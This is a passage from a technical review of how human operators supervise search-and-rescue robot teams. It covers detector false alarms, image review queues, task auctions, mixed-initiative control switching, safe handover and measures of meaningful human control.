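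*LiDAR-guided object search and detection in Subterranean Environments* (2022) reports that its method generated 334 object proposals on the longest route of any CERBERUS robot in the final, and that 53.4% of them were correct. An operator who reviewed them all in the hour would have had about 11 seconds for each, with three more robots to supervise. However, the proposals were meant to direct a camera to take a closer look, so a wrong one would take up camera time before it took up any of the operator's.

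### Picture queues instead of live video

CSIRO's operators opened detections later when they were also directing robots, so it may help to separate the two tasks. In *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, Wang, Kolling and colleagues tested a display that does this. It stores every video frame with the robot's position and laser scan, and first shows the frame that covers the most ground the operator has not yet seen. An operator who thinks a frame shows a victim can open other pictures taken nearby.

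After 15 minutes of exploration, the first ten pictures showed 70% of the area the robots had covered, and the first hundred showed 90%. Twelve robots record three hours of video in that time, but an operator can view a hundred pictures in about eight minutes, at five seconds each.

Thirty-two volunteers supervised 12 simulated robots for 15 minutes with each display.

| Average per session | Live video | Picture queue |
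|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Victims on camera whom the operator did not mark | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| False marks | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Times the operator steered a robot by hand | 21 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the queue reduces errors, and workload ratings were also lower with it. But operators did not find more victims with the queue, and about two-thirds of the fall in misses came from fewer victims appearing on camera. Adding the first two rows gives 18.4 victims on camera with live video, of which operators marked 49%, and 16.0 with the queue, of which they marked 53%. It is unclear why fewer victims appeared with the queue, since the area explored did not differ significantly. The reduction in false marks is better evidence for the queue.

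In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues added an automatic detector to the ranking. They multiplied the amount of new ground in each picture by the estimated probability that the picture showed a victim. This probability never fell below 10%, so a picture in which the detector found no victim could still reach the operator if it showed enough new ground. Among 30 volunteers, the number of missed victims fell from 8.7 with live video to 7.2, but the number found again did not increase.

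Some of the volunteers also saw boxes around suspected victims. The detector worked unrealistically well on simulated pictures, so the researchers added random false boxes to a fifth of the low-scoring pictures. Volunteers with boxes made 52.9% more false marks than those without and reported a higher workload, but they did not miss fewer victims. The trouble was partly that the queue kept showing victims they had already marked, and they sometimes marked the same one two or three times. A queue that remembered their marks might make the boxes less harmful. In this experiment, however, using the detector only to choose the pictures worked better.

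Reviewing recorded images works best when the target stays put. Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Asynchronous Displays for Multi-UV Search Tasks*, list moving targets among the difficulties of asynchronous displays. A lost hiker may have moved in the ten minutes since a picture was taken, whereas a trapped miner will still be in the same place.

### How long to look

A reviewer also has to decide how long to spend on each picture. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up at an average rate μ while random noise of strength σ pushes it up and down. If the operator has no initial leaning and must decide after t seconds, her chance of being right is

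Φ(μ√t / σ)

With μ/σ = 0.5, an invented value, the operator is right 69% of the time after one second, 84% after four and 98% after 16. In 64 seconds, she could judge four pictures almost perfectly, or judge 16 and get 13 or 14 right. Short looks are therefore better when the queue is long, unless a single mistake would be very serious.

Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings, in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, report the opposite pattern from earlier experiments with simulated drones. Their estimates of the chance that an operator finds the target closely follow

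P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.3 + 0.037t))

with t in seconds. (The paper prints 0.037 with a minus sign, which would make the chance rise and contradict its own table.) The chance is 77% for searches that last 30 seconds, 52% for 60 seconds and 11% for two minutes.

The two results are compatible. In the first model, someone other than the operator sets the search time. In the drone experiments, operators probably finished easy searches quickly and spent longer on difficult ones. The curve therefore suggests that a search that has already taken two minutes will probably fail, but it doesn't show that looking longer makes people worse at searching.

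The chance that a search will succeed matters when software plans the operator's time. In one example by Bertuccelli and colleagues, extending a mission from 245 to 400 time units lets the operator complete tasks worth 22.5 points instead of 12.4. If each task is weighted by its chance of success, the total rises only from 5.0 to 6.3, because most of the extra time goes to long searches that rarely succeed.

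### Which pictures deserve a second look

When the time for one picture is up, the operator can move on and return to it later. About 14% of the flags from the higher-threshold detector described earlier are genuine. If the operator accepts 90% of genuine flags and 10% of false ones, a flag she has rejected has less than a 2% chance of being genuine. An unopened flag is about eight times as likely to be genuine, so she should review all the unopened flags before she returns to her rejections.

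Only 59% of the flags she has accepted are genuine, because so many of the flags she received were false. Of those also accepted on a second, independent look, 93% are genuine. When acting on a flag puts rescuers at risk, the second look should therefore go to accepted flags first.

Srivastava and colleagues combine such repeated judgements automatically. Their software keeps a running total for each region and updates it after every answer from the operator:

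New total = max(0, old total + ln [P(answer | target) / P(answer | no target)])

With the same reviewer, each "yes" adds 2.2 and each "no" subtracts 2.2, so starting from zero, it takes two more yeses than noes to reach a limit of 4. Answers from a less reliable reviewer change the total less. The drone is more likely to return to regions where a target seems likely, so it collects new pictures for the next judgement. These pictures have to be independent, or at least taken from a different angle, because a reviewer will answer "yes" on every pass if a log looks like a person from above.

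### Choosing how carefully to inspect

*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) studies a reviewer who can inspect each item with normal or high care, skip it, or rest. High care gives better results but takes longer and tires her. The model assumes that people work fastest under moderate strain and slow down when bored or overloaded. Under certain conditions, the best policy is for the reviewer to switch from one level of care to another at set queue lengths.

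Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, then tested the idea with 100 online participants who looked for mines in simulated underwater videos. Normal care meant watching a video at three times the speed of high care. Participants also had to press a key when a green light turned red, and the software used their reaction times and their performance on the videos to estimate their workload. It then chose the level of care with the highest expected score:

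Points per video = 100 × share of mines found − 30 × false alarms − 2 × videos waiting

The software recommended high care when the queue was short and the participant seemed overloaded. High care takes longer, but overloaded participants found far fewer mines than others at normal speed, while workload made little difference at slow speed. Participants who chose for themselves tended to do the reverse, and they hardly responded to the length of the queue.

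| Average score | Participant chooses | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or high care | 1,317 | 1,666 |
| Same, with the option to hand a video to automation | 911 | 1,370 |

These are gains of 26.5% and 50.3% in the score, not in the number of mines found. Over 48 videos, the first gain is about seven points per video. A queue shorter by three or four videos would produce that gain even if no more mines were found.

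The larger percentage also comes from the weaker arrangement, in which participants could hand over videos. They scored less with this option, whether they or the software made the choice. Gupta and Srivastava call the software's score with the option "marginally lower" than without it, but the difference is 18%, and their published averages and spreads make it about as statistically clear as the 26.5% gain. The automation was supposed to find only 30% of the mines, so handing over a video usually lost points. A better detector could change that result. Each row also compares different groups of 20 people, who were not selected for experience in mine detection.

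### What software finds in drone pictures

Detectors can perform much worse on new terrain than their published scores suggest. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested a small standard detector on pictures from mountain search exercises, always at locations absent from its training. They set its threshold to give 0.5 false alarms per picture at one location. With the same threshold elsewhere, it found 45% of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per picture. In an earlier run with the same procedure, false alarms were more than three times the target. A team that staffs its review desk according to the target could face a queue several times as long as planned.

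A second model on the ground then re-scored the detector's 16 best image sections from each picture. This raised the share of people found to 54%, with an improvement at 10 of 15 locations. False alarms fell to an average of 0.64 per picture, but they rose at some locations, and the overall drop could be due to chance. The method needs only 154 kilobytes per picture, which suits a weak radio link.

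Even 0.64 false alarms per picture is a lot for human reviewers. In a study summarised by Venkat and Anjali, Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad. At 0.64 per frame, that would mean about 12,000 false alarms, which would take almost 17 hours to review at five seconds each. The detector had found 84% of people on a standard test set, but in this search it gave no useful lead. It labelled bushes and rocks as people and missed members of the search team. Other researchers tested software that looks for anything unusual on pictures from a police search over forest. Fewer than 3.5% of its flags were correct, so a reviewer would open about 28 or more flags for each correct one.

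A person who lies still is especially hard to find. In Venkat and Anjali's own drone footage, a walking person was among the standard detector's 16 best candidates in up to 92% of frames shot from 117 metres. For a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, the figure was between 0% and 7.5%. An injured hiker is more likely to resemble the motionless person.

Thermal cameras can do much better in suitable conditions. A drone built by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber combined thermal images taken along its route to see through gaps in the foliage, and found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest with one false alert. It flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and covered only about six hectares in eight flights.

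In the dark, detection software can fail to find anyone in pictures from an ordinary colour camera. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a paper by two high-school authors, added simulated smoke, rain, dust and poor light to standard search pictures. On one of the two picture sets, three detectors lost at most 11% of their finds in rain. In the darkest setting, equivalent to dim dusk, none of the three found anyone in either set. In 300 real night pictures from drones, the software found only 2 of 759 people. Training with milder darkness helped somewhat in simulated dusk but not in the real night pictures.

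In the chain calculation, the detector's 0.8 then becomes zero, and an operator who sees only flagged pictures can't make up for it. She also gets no warning, because her queue is empty both when nobody is there and when the detector misses the people who are. The search map should therefore leave an area marked as unsearched if its pictures were darker than those on which the team tested the detector.

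## Ways of directing robots and taking over from them

An area that stays marked as unsearched needs another visit, which the operator can arrange in several ways. The methods further down the table require fewer commands but give her less control over exactly what happens.

| Form of input | What the operator decides | What it demands | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Every movement | Unbroken attention and a fast radio link | Nobody watches the other robots |
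| Waypoint | One destination, sometimes a heading | A few seconds and a good view of the local map | The robot ends up in a worse spot |
| Task assignment | Which robot does which job | Knowing where each robot is and what it can do | A distant robot gets the job |
| Priority area | Where to search first | An overview of the whole search | The mark has no effect |
| Planner's goals | Time limits, safety distances, the value of new ground | Knowing how the planner will respond | One wrong setting spoils many decisions |

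### How a marked area changes the robots' choices

CSIRO's directed autonomy works like an auction. Robots bid for tasks, such as exploring a particular edge of the map, and the operator changes the bids by marking regions. She doesn't have to pick a robot or work out which one is nearest.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two edges of the map, one in the west and one in the east, are each worth 80 points. Each robot bids an edge's value minus its travel time there in seconds. Robot A is 10 seconds from the western edge and 40 from the eastern one, while Robot B is 30 seconds from the western edge and 60 from the eastern one. The operator then marks the east as a priority, which doubles its value.

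| | Bid for the western edge | Bid for the eastern edge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A, before the mark | 70 | 40 |
| Robot B, before the mark | 50 | 20 |
| Robot A, after the mark | 70 | 120 |
| Robot B, after the mark | 50 | 100 |

Before the mark, the highest bid sends robot A west and leaves the east to robot B, which takes a minute to get there. After the mark, the robots swap areas, and robot A reaches the east in 40 seconds.

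When an operator marks an area as a priority, the mark can only change bids for tasks that already exist. No priority, however high, would have sent the mine robot past the ventilation sheet, because its map showed no edge to explore there. A higher priority might have sent MARBLE's robot into the fog, where the planner had a route, but not into the narrow cave passage, where it had none. As soon as the operator marks an area, the interface should therefore show which robot will go there and when, or that none will.

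### What guidance adds to a planner

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues used a simulator to test how much an operator adds to such an auction. Three aircraft and a boat looked for moving targets, tracked the ones they found and attacked hostile ones. Each vehicle first chose the tasks that would add most to its own plan and bid the amount they would add. The vehicles then exchanged bids, and each task went to the highest bidder. They repeated these two steps until no conflicts remained.

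This planner handled four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. When a vehicle had time to spare, the planner mapped out its search only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. Operators could make up for this by adding search tasks in distant areas. The software proposed plans every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and operators could change these too.

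With this guidance, the vehicles found up to 50% more targets than under an operator who accepted every plan. The gain was more than 20% at each of the three intervals. The vehicles also searched up to 30% more ground at the two shorter intervals, but not significantly more at the longest. Guidance made no measurable difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed (p = 0.974) or to tracking, where the planner already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time. Tracking depends on calculating when to revisit a moving target, and software does that faster and more precisely than a person.

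The 50% applies to good operators. The comparison uses only the nine of 31 participants who reviewed the plans as often as instructed. These nine also performed better than the rest, so an average operator would probably have contributed less. They were compared with one person who ran 27 missions without changing a plan or adding a search task.

### Adjusting the planner's goals

*Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning* (Lin and Goodrich, 2015) tests a tool that lets a searcher shape a drone's path without drawing it. The screen shows a map of where the missing person is likely to be. The searcher can set an endpoint, and she uses a slider to choose how many minutes the drone should spend on the way there. The software immediately draws the path the drone would fly. Once she approves it, she plans the next stretch in the same way, and continues until the flight time runs out.

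Twenty-six students used this tool to plan 60-minute flights by steering a simulated drone with the arrow keys and by joining ready-made spirals, lines and back-and-forth patterns. They had five minutes to plan each flight and answered chat messages while planning. A flight's score is its probability of finding the person, as a percentage of the best result any participant achieved in the same scenario.

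| | Arrow keys | Patterns | Sliding autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 59.4% | 72.8% | 94.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |

On its own, the tool's planner scored 96.1% in the easier scenario and 78.3% in the harder one, where vegetation made people difficult to see in places. Of the 26 participants, 23 beat the planner's score when using the tool in the easier scenario, and 24 did in the harder one.

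It is less clear that the participants were needed. In the harder scenario, a slower planner that kept improving the paths of several faster ones beat the participants' average by about 5%. Lin and Goodrich also found that one well-placed endpoint, the best of three tries, was enough to reach 99.5% and 98.6%. Most participants gave more input than that and did worse.

The participants saw the same map as the planner, and their score depended only on what was on it. They could therefore improve on the planner only by correcting its weak calculations, which better software could also do. In a real search, the person may know something that isn't on the map, such as that a ground team has just found a jacket. Such knowledge is the better reason to keep a searcher involved, but the experiment didn't test its value.

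Most participants (69%) still preferred the patterns. The tool had no undo button, and its paths could be surprising. If a participant set an endpoint in one area, the drone might spend most of the flight in another and reach the chosen area only at the end, because that path collected more probability. Some participants then used the slider to force the planner to do what they wanted.

### Orders in plain language

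An operator could also tell a robot to "search the second gallery on the left". The software then has to recognise the words, turn them into a task and find the place on the map. If these steps succeeded 98%, 95% and 90% of the time (invented values), the robot would interpret about 84% of orders correctly.

Some wrong orders are harmless because the robot can't carry them out, but those that make sense are worse. A robot that has confused the second gallery with the third will explore the third without any sign of trouble, and the operator may believe that the second has been searched. To guard against this, the interface can draw the area on the map and wait for the operator's approval. If she notices nine out of ten mistakes, the share of wrong orders falls to 1.6%.

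But the check takes time, and marking the gallery with a mouse may be just as quick. Language is more useful for instructions that are hard to draw, such as "stay out of any gallery with standing water". A system like KnowNo could request clarification of ambiguous orders, but not of orders it misinterprets with high confidence.

### Who may change the mode

How much the robots do by themselves can change during a mission. Under adjustable autonomy, only the operator can change it, and under adaptive autonomy only the system can. Under mixed initiative, either can.

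*On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) compared adaptive autonomy, adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative, using teams of 200 simulated searchers looking for five missing people and the contents of their backpacks. Each mission lasted up to ten minutes. With adaptive autonomy, the operator only judged the items that the searchers found. When she confirmed one as a backpack item, some of the searchers narrowed their spacing from 30 metres to 6 and searched the ground around it. With adjustable autonomy, she had to order such a search. With mixed initiative, either she or the searchers could start this search, and searchers that had finished a task chose new ground without waiting for her.

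The table gives the main results from 18 participants and 72 missions.

| | Adjustable | Adaptive | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | Under 55% | Almost 90% | 63% |
| Time searchers stood idle | 18% | None | None |
| Average time to judge an item, in simulator steps | 923 | 163 | 550 |
| Missing people found | More | Fewest | More |

Teams with adaptive autonomy covered the most ground but found the fewest people. In the other two modes, mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy, operators concentrated the search on likely areas, where a second pass was more useful than a first pass elsewhere. Mixed-initiative teams did not find clearly more people than adjustable-autonomy teams, but they needed less of the operator's time and left no searcher waiting for orders. Adaptive teams did worse partly because their searchers chose areas poorly, so better software might reduce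 the gap.

The operators tended to send searchers on long journeys when others were closer. An auction like CSIRO's avoids this because longer travel times lower a searcher's bid.

*Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, by Wang and Lewis, describes a smaller experiment in which 14 people searched a simulated damaged building with three robots, for 20 minutes in each of two modes. In manual mode, the robots moved only on command. In mixed mode, they explored by themselves and avoided each other's areas, and the operator could redirect or steer any of them. The researchers also ran the robots 32 times without an operator.

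Mixed teams explored more ground than manual ones (p < 0.004). They also found more victims, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.088), although the paper's conclusion presents it as a result. The robots alone explored about as much as the mixed teams but found a median of 5 of the 14 victims, while people, with the manual and mixed modes combined, found 7 in one arena and 8 in the other. Because the robots couldn't recognise victims, Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found if it appeared on camera at a certain size for two seconds. A more generous rule would have raised the robots' score.

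Operators who switched more often between robots found more victims in both modes. Frequent checks may help operators see more of what passes the cameras, or skilled operators may simply work faster.

### Help that comes on when the operator falls behind

An adaptive system can also respond to the operator's performance. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment in which 16 people supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle on five-minute military missions. They also answered radio calls and reported whenever an icon moved on a map. Halfway through, software could take over identifying targets. It always did so in the static condition, but in the adaptive condition it did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon moves so far.

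| After the halfway point | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | Fewest | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 1 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The differences between static and adaptive help are significant for icon moves and workload, but they are puzzling. By the published counts, the software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so nearly everyone got the same help at the same moment in both conditions. The advantage of adaptive help therefore can't come mainly from withholding help when people didn't need it. The experiment supports giving overloaded operators some help, but it is weak evidence for adapting that help to the person.

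### A controller that measures progress

*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) describes a controller that switches a robot between teleoperation and autonomous driving. The operator can also switch modes by pressing a button.

The controller runs a second planner in the background, with an ideal map that contains no unexpected obstacles and no sensor noise. This planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed and smooths the result:

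Eₜ = 0.06 × eₜ + 0.94 × Eₜ₋₁

where eₜ is the latest gap in speed and Eₜ the smoothed gap. Each new measurement counts for only 6%, so a short pause has little effect. The threshold for a switch is about 0.07 metres per second. The largest possible gap is 0.1, because the robot can't change its speed by more than that at once. If a robot that was doing well stops dead, the smoothed gap passes 0.07 after 20 measurements.

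Chiou and colleagues chose these values by replaying earlier runs in which people had switched modes themselves, and looking for settings that would have made the controller switch at similar moments. They also made the controller do nothing while the robot is reversing, since whoever is driving is probably trying to free it.

If the operator is driving and makes no progress, the software takes over, and if the software makes no progress, the operator gets control. The controller assumes that the other side can solve the problem and is willing to take over, without working out which of them would do better.

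Such a controller, using the mine plan as its ideal map, might have detected the trouble at the ventilation sheet, because the plan shows an open gallery there and the robot wasn't getting through. But this works only while the goal is behind the sheet, because a robot that gives up that goal and picks another will seem to be making good progress.

### When operator and robot take control from each other

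In the first test, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise hampered the software in one part, and the operators had to solve puzzles in another. In the second test, 12 people used a real robot to search a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood for victims. A box missing from the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

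| | Only the operator switches | Either switches | Only the controller switches | Teleoperation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, time | 419 s | 374 s | 392 s | – |
| Simulation, switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Real robot, time | 328 s | 350 s | – | 366 s |
| Real robot, switches per run | 9.1 | 15.1 | – | – |

Mixed initiative was fastest in the simulation. But the figures in the first column come from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer, because half the participants started with each. Even with mixed initiative, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches.

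The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Operators were significantly faster when they did all the switching themselves than with teleoperation alone, but mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either.

Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts for control between the operator and the controller. An operator would drive up to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvre slowly past the box. The controller detected a lack of progress towards the goal and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back. Some participants found this intrusive. The controller could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the conflicts lasted longer than that.

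The switch counts are consistent with operators reversing most of the controller's decisions. The controller made 3.4 switches per run, and the operators made 11.7, which was 2.6 more than when they had sole control. Runs with more switches by the controller also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), but this may be because slow drivers triggered it more often.

This happened because the operator had changed the goal without telling the controller. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that infers the operator's intention, explains each switch and negotiates instead of overriding. Two simpler measures might prevent many conflicts. The operator could have a button for "I'm inspecting something", and the controller could take over without asking only when nobody has touched the joystick for some time. An operator who is steering can answer a question, and the controller was most useful when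 the joystick was idle.

### A safe handover

Chiou's controller announced each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. The operator therefore knew who was driving, but only after the change. A safer procedure, pieced together from the failures described so far, would have five steps:

1. The side that wants the change asks for it and gives a reason, such as "no progress for 20 seconds".
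2. The display shows the robot's speed, tilt and heading, the nearest obstacles, its current goal, what it has already tried, and how old the camera picture is.
3. The operator accepts with a deliberate action that she can't perform by brushing against the joystick.
4. The robot confirms the change, and the display shows who has control until the next one.
5. The robot discards any command sent before the change, since a weak link can deliver it seconds late.

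Until the fourth step, the side that had control keeps it. The emergency stop must work at any time and without confirmation.

The robot needs a safe default action in case the operator doesn't answer. A ground robot can usually stop and wait, unless water is rising or it is blocking the way out. A drone can wait only until its battery holds just enough for the return flight. The team should choose these defaults before the mission, and the display should count down to them so that the operator knows what will happen if she doesn't answer.

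A robot under teleoperation must also stop by itself when the link drops. If it travels at speed v, waits τ seconds for the next signal and then brakes at a rate of a, it covers

Stopping distance = v × τ + v² / (2a)

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels 75 cm after losing its control signal if it waits one second and then brakes at 0.5 m/s². Cutting the wait to 0.2 seconds shortens the distance to 35 cm, but the robot will then also stop for brief gaps in the signal.

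Robots that plan for themselves can keep working when they lose contact with the operator. In Cummings and colleagues' system, vehicles that lose contact with the ground station keep following their plans, and they can still swap tasks because the planning software runs on board. But the operator must approve new plans, so the list of tasks stays as it was when the link failed.

Chiou and colleagues argue that mixed initiative provides a fallback when the operator loses contact with the robot, since the controller can switch to autonomous driving. They didn't test this, and their switching rule would first need to change, because if the robot then got stuck, the controller would hand it back to an operator who can't reach it. The controller therefore has to rule out teleoperation when the link is lost, and the robot should instead retrace its path to the last place where it had a signal.

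A robot that explores out of radio range cannot report what it finds until it is back in range. If it detects a miner ten minutes after losing the link and returns after forty, the rescue team learns of him half an hour late. The team can reduce this delay by setting a shorter limit for exploring alone, or by having the robot turn back as soon as it has a likely detection.

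## When final authority gives a person real control

Some teams try to keep a person in control by making the robot ask for approval before every action. Suppose the mine robot asks before it enters each new stretch of gallery, about 30 times an hour, and one proposal in 500 is wrong. The operator then has a reason to refuse about once every 17 hours. If she approved everything without looking, she would still be right 99.8% of the time. Until the first wrong proposal, her log would look the same as that of a colleague who studied each proposal.

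The robot can't move on without the supervisor's consent, so she has full authority. Her control over the outcome depends on whether she refuses the one proposal in 500 that she should.

### Why approval becomes a habit

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets the hardest cases without the routine work that would have kept them in practice, and between those cases has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than before.

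People are bad at watching such processes. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand that moved in equal steps but occasionally made a double step. They missed about one double step in six in the first half-hour and about one in four in the second. Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance.

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has worked well so far. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed it in 1993 with people doing several simulated flight tasks at once while software monitored the engine gauges. People noticed only about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the gauges to watch missed few failures, so the cause was competition for attention more than laziness. Some of this neglect is sensible, because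 under the earlier formula for how often to check, an operator should check a robot a tenth as often if it stalls a hundredth as often.

An operator who notices a failure may still have lost track of what the robot was doing, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found in 1995 that people whose decisions had been fully automated knew less about the situation, and decided more slowly once the software failed, than people who had worked without it.

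People who keep the final decision can still become complacent and rely too much on automation, according to research cited in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026). Formal authority may reduce these effects, though. In an experiment described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and pilots either made the weapons release decision themselves or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept the decision responded faster in a separate monitoring task.

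Control also depends on what people do with the attention that automation frees, and an operator with six robots always has another task to turn to. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of the situation with automation than when driving manually. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, describe the findings on partial automation as mixed.

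### Better routine work, worse failures

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to test whether more automation helps in routine work and hurts when the automation fails. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the measure always falls as automation increases) to +1 (it always rises).

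| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance is solid, but the losses are less certain. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, only the gain would be significant. Most participants were students.

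The damage seemed to be greatest when automation went from providing information to choosing an action. In experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90, but the values for individual experiments indicate that this figure comes from only two of them, both by members of the team that pooled the results. An operator who approves proposals is working with automation that chooses, because the robot has already selected the action.

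The experiment closest to robot supervision fits the pattern. Li, Wickens and colleagues varied the level of automation used to control a simulated robotic arm. According to the values in the pooled analysis, each increase in automation improved routine performance and lowered both workload and awareness.

The main challenge to the idea that more automation makes operators worse at handling faults comes from nuclear power. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope control-room simulator, where software helped crews run test procedures at several degrees of automation. Crews with more automation handled faults no worse and scored higher on awareness.

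Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the support software never failed. The fault was a valve that didn't close, and working software might well help people deal with that. They add that the study did not measure routine performance and that eight crews per condition may have been too few. The awareness questions were about which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators did rate themselves as further out of the loop with more automation.

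Wickens and his co-authors are defending their own analysis, but their point about the valve is good and applies to the mine. When a track breaks and the planning software still works, the operator is in the same position as the control-room crews. When the software maps a curtain as a wall, the automation itself has failed, as in the pooled experiments. Wickens and his co-authors call the question open for complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally whether performance data can predict how people will do in any reasonably complex system. If they are right, a team learns little about its own operators from an average over 18 other experiments and has to test those operators.

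### Reasons and responsibility

"Meaningful human control" began as a term in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that people who agree that humans should keep control often disagree about what makes it meaningful. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Tracing requires that one can trace an outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

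Most applications concern weapons and cars, and there seem to be none published for search robots, so the invented mine mission will serve as an example. Suppose the rescuers hear knocking from behind the ventilation sheet. That is a strong reason to search there, but the robot would still turn back and reject the operator's waypoint. The system tracks this reason only because the operator can take the controls and drive the robot through.

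An approval button would not have helped, because the robot never proposed going behind the sheet. An operator with only a veto can block bad proposals, but she can't make the robot take a good option it hasn't proposed.

Tracing can fail even when everyone does their job. For example, the engineers may know that the laser scanner registers plastic as solid but have no part in the mission, while the operator is responsible for the mission but doesn't know about the problem. Nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Briefing the operator could fix this without any change to the robot.

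Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. To meet both, an operator needs the authority, information, time and ability to change the outcome, and an approval button provides only the authority.

### How much of the outcome comes from the operator

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number for the human contribution. If Y is the machine's recommendation and X the person's final decision, then

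Human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p. H(X | Y) is how unpredictable the decision remains once the recommendation is known. If the operator always follows the robot, H(X | Y) is zero and so is her share. If her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations, her share is 100%.

Suppose a robot recommends "search" and "skip" equally often, and the operator is equally likely to override either recommendation. If she agrees with the robot 80% of the time, her share of control is 72%. Her share falls to 47% at 90% agreement and 8% at 99%.

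An operator should overrule a smaller share of the machine's false flags when the machine is much better informed than she is. For example, an operator whose own sensitivity (d′) is 1 and who favors neither answer should overrule 38% of the false flags from a detector whose sensitivity is also 1. If the detector's sensitivity is 2.3, she should overrule only 7%, because when she disagrees with it, she is usually wrong.

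In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the human share falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and is close to zero at triple, even though the person can override every decision. The model leaves out time, so it gives the same result whether the person must approve each action or can only veto it. The choice between approval and veto matters a great deal when a lifebuoy drone has one minute left over the water.

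The human share rises again if the person and the designers value the outcomes differently. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, a large enough difference in thresholds raises the human share from under 10% to 40–50%. A rescuer who considers missing a miner far worse than the designers assumed should therefore follow the detector less closely, even if it is more sensitive than she is.

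Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with what people did. Sixty students played quality inspectors who judged by length whether a rectangle was defective, helped by a red or green signal from a classifier. The judgement was hard for half of the students and easier for the rest, and everyone worked with both a weak and a strong classifier.

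| Person's sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Best human share, by the model | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

In the second row, people with poor information contributed almost four times as much as they should have according to the model, which made the results worse. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, so they would have done better to copy its signal every time.

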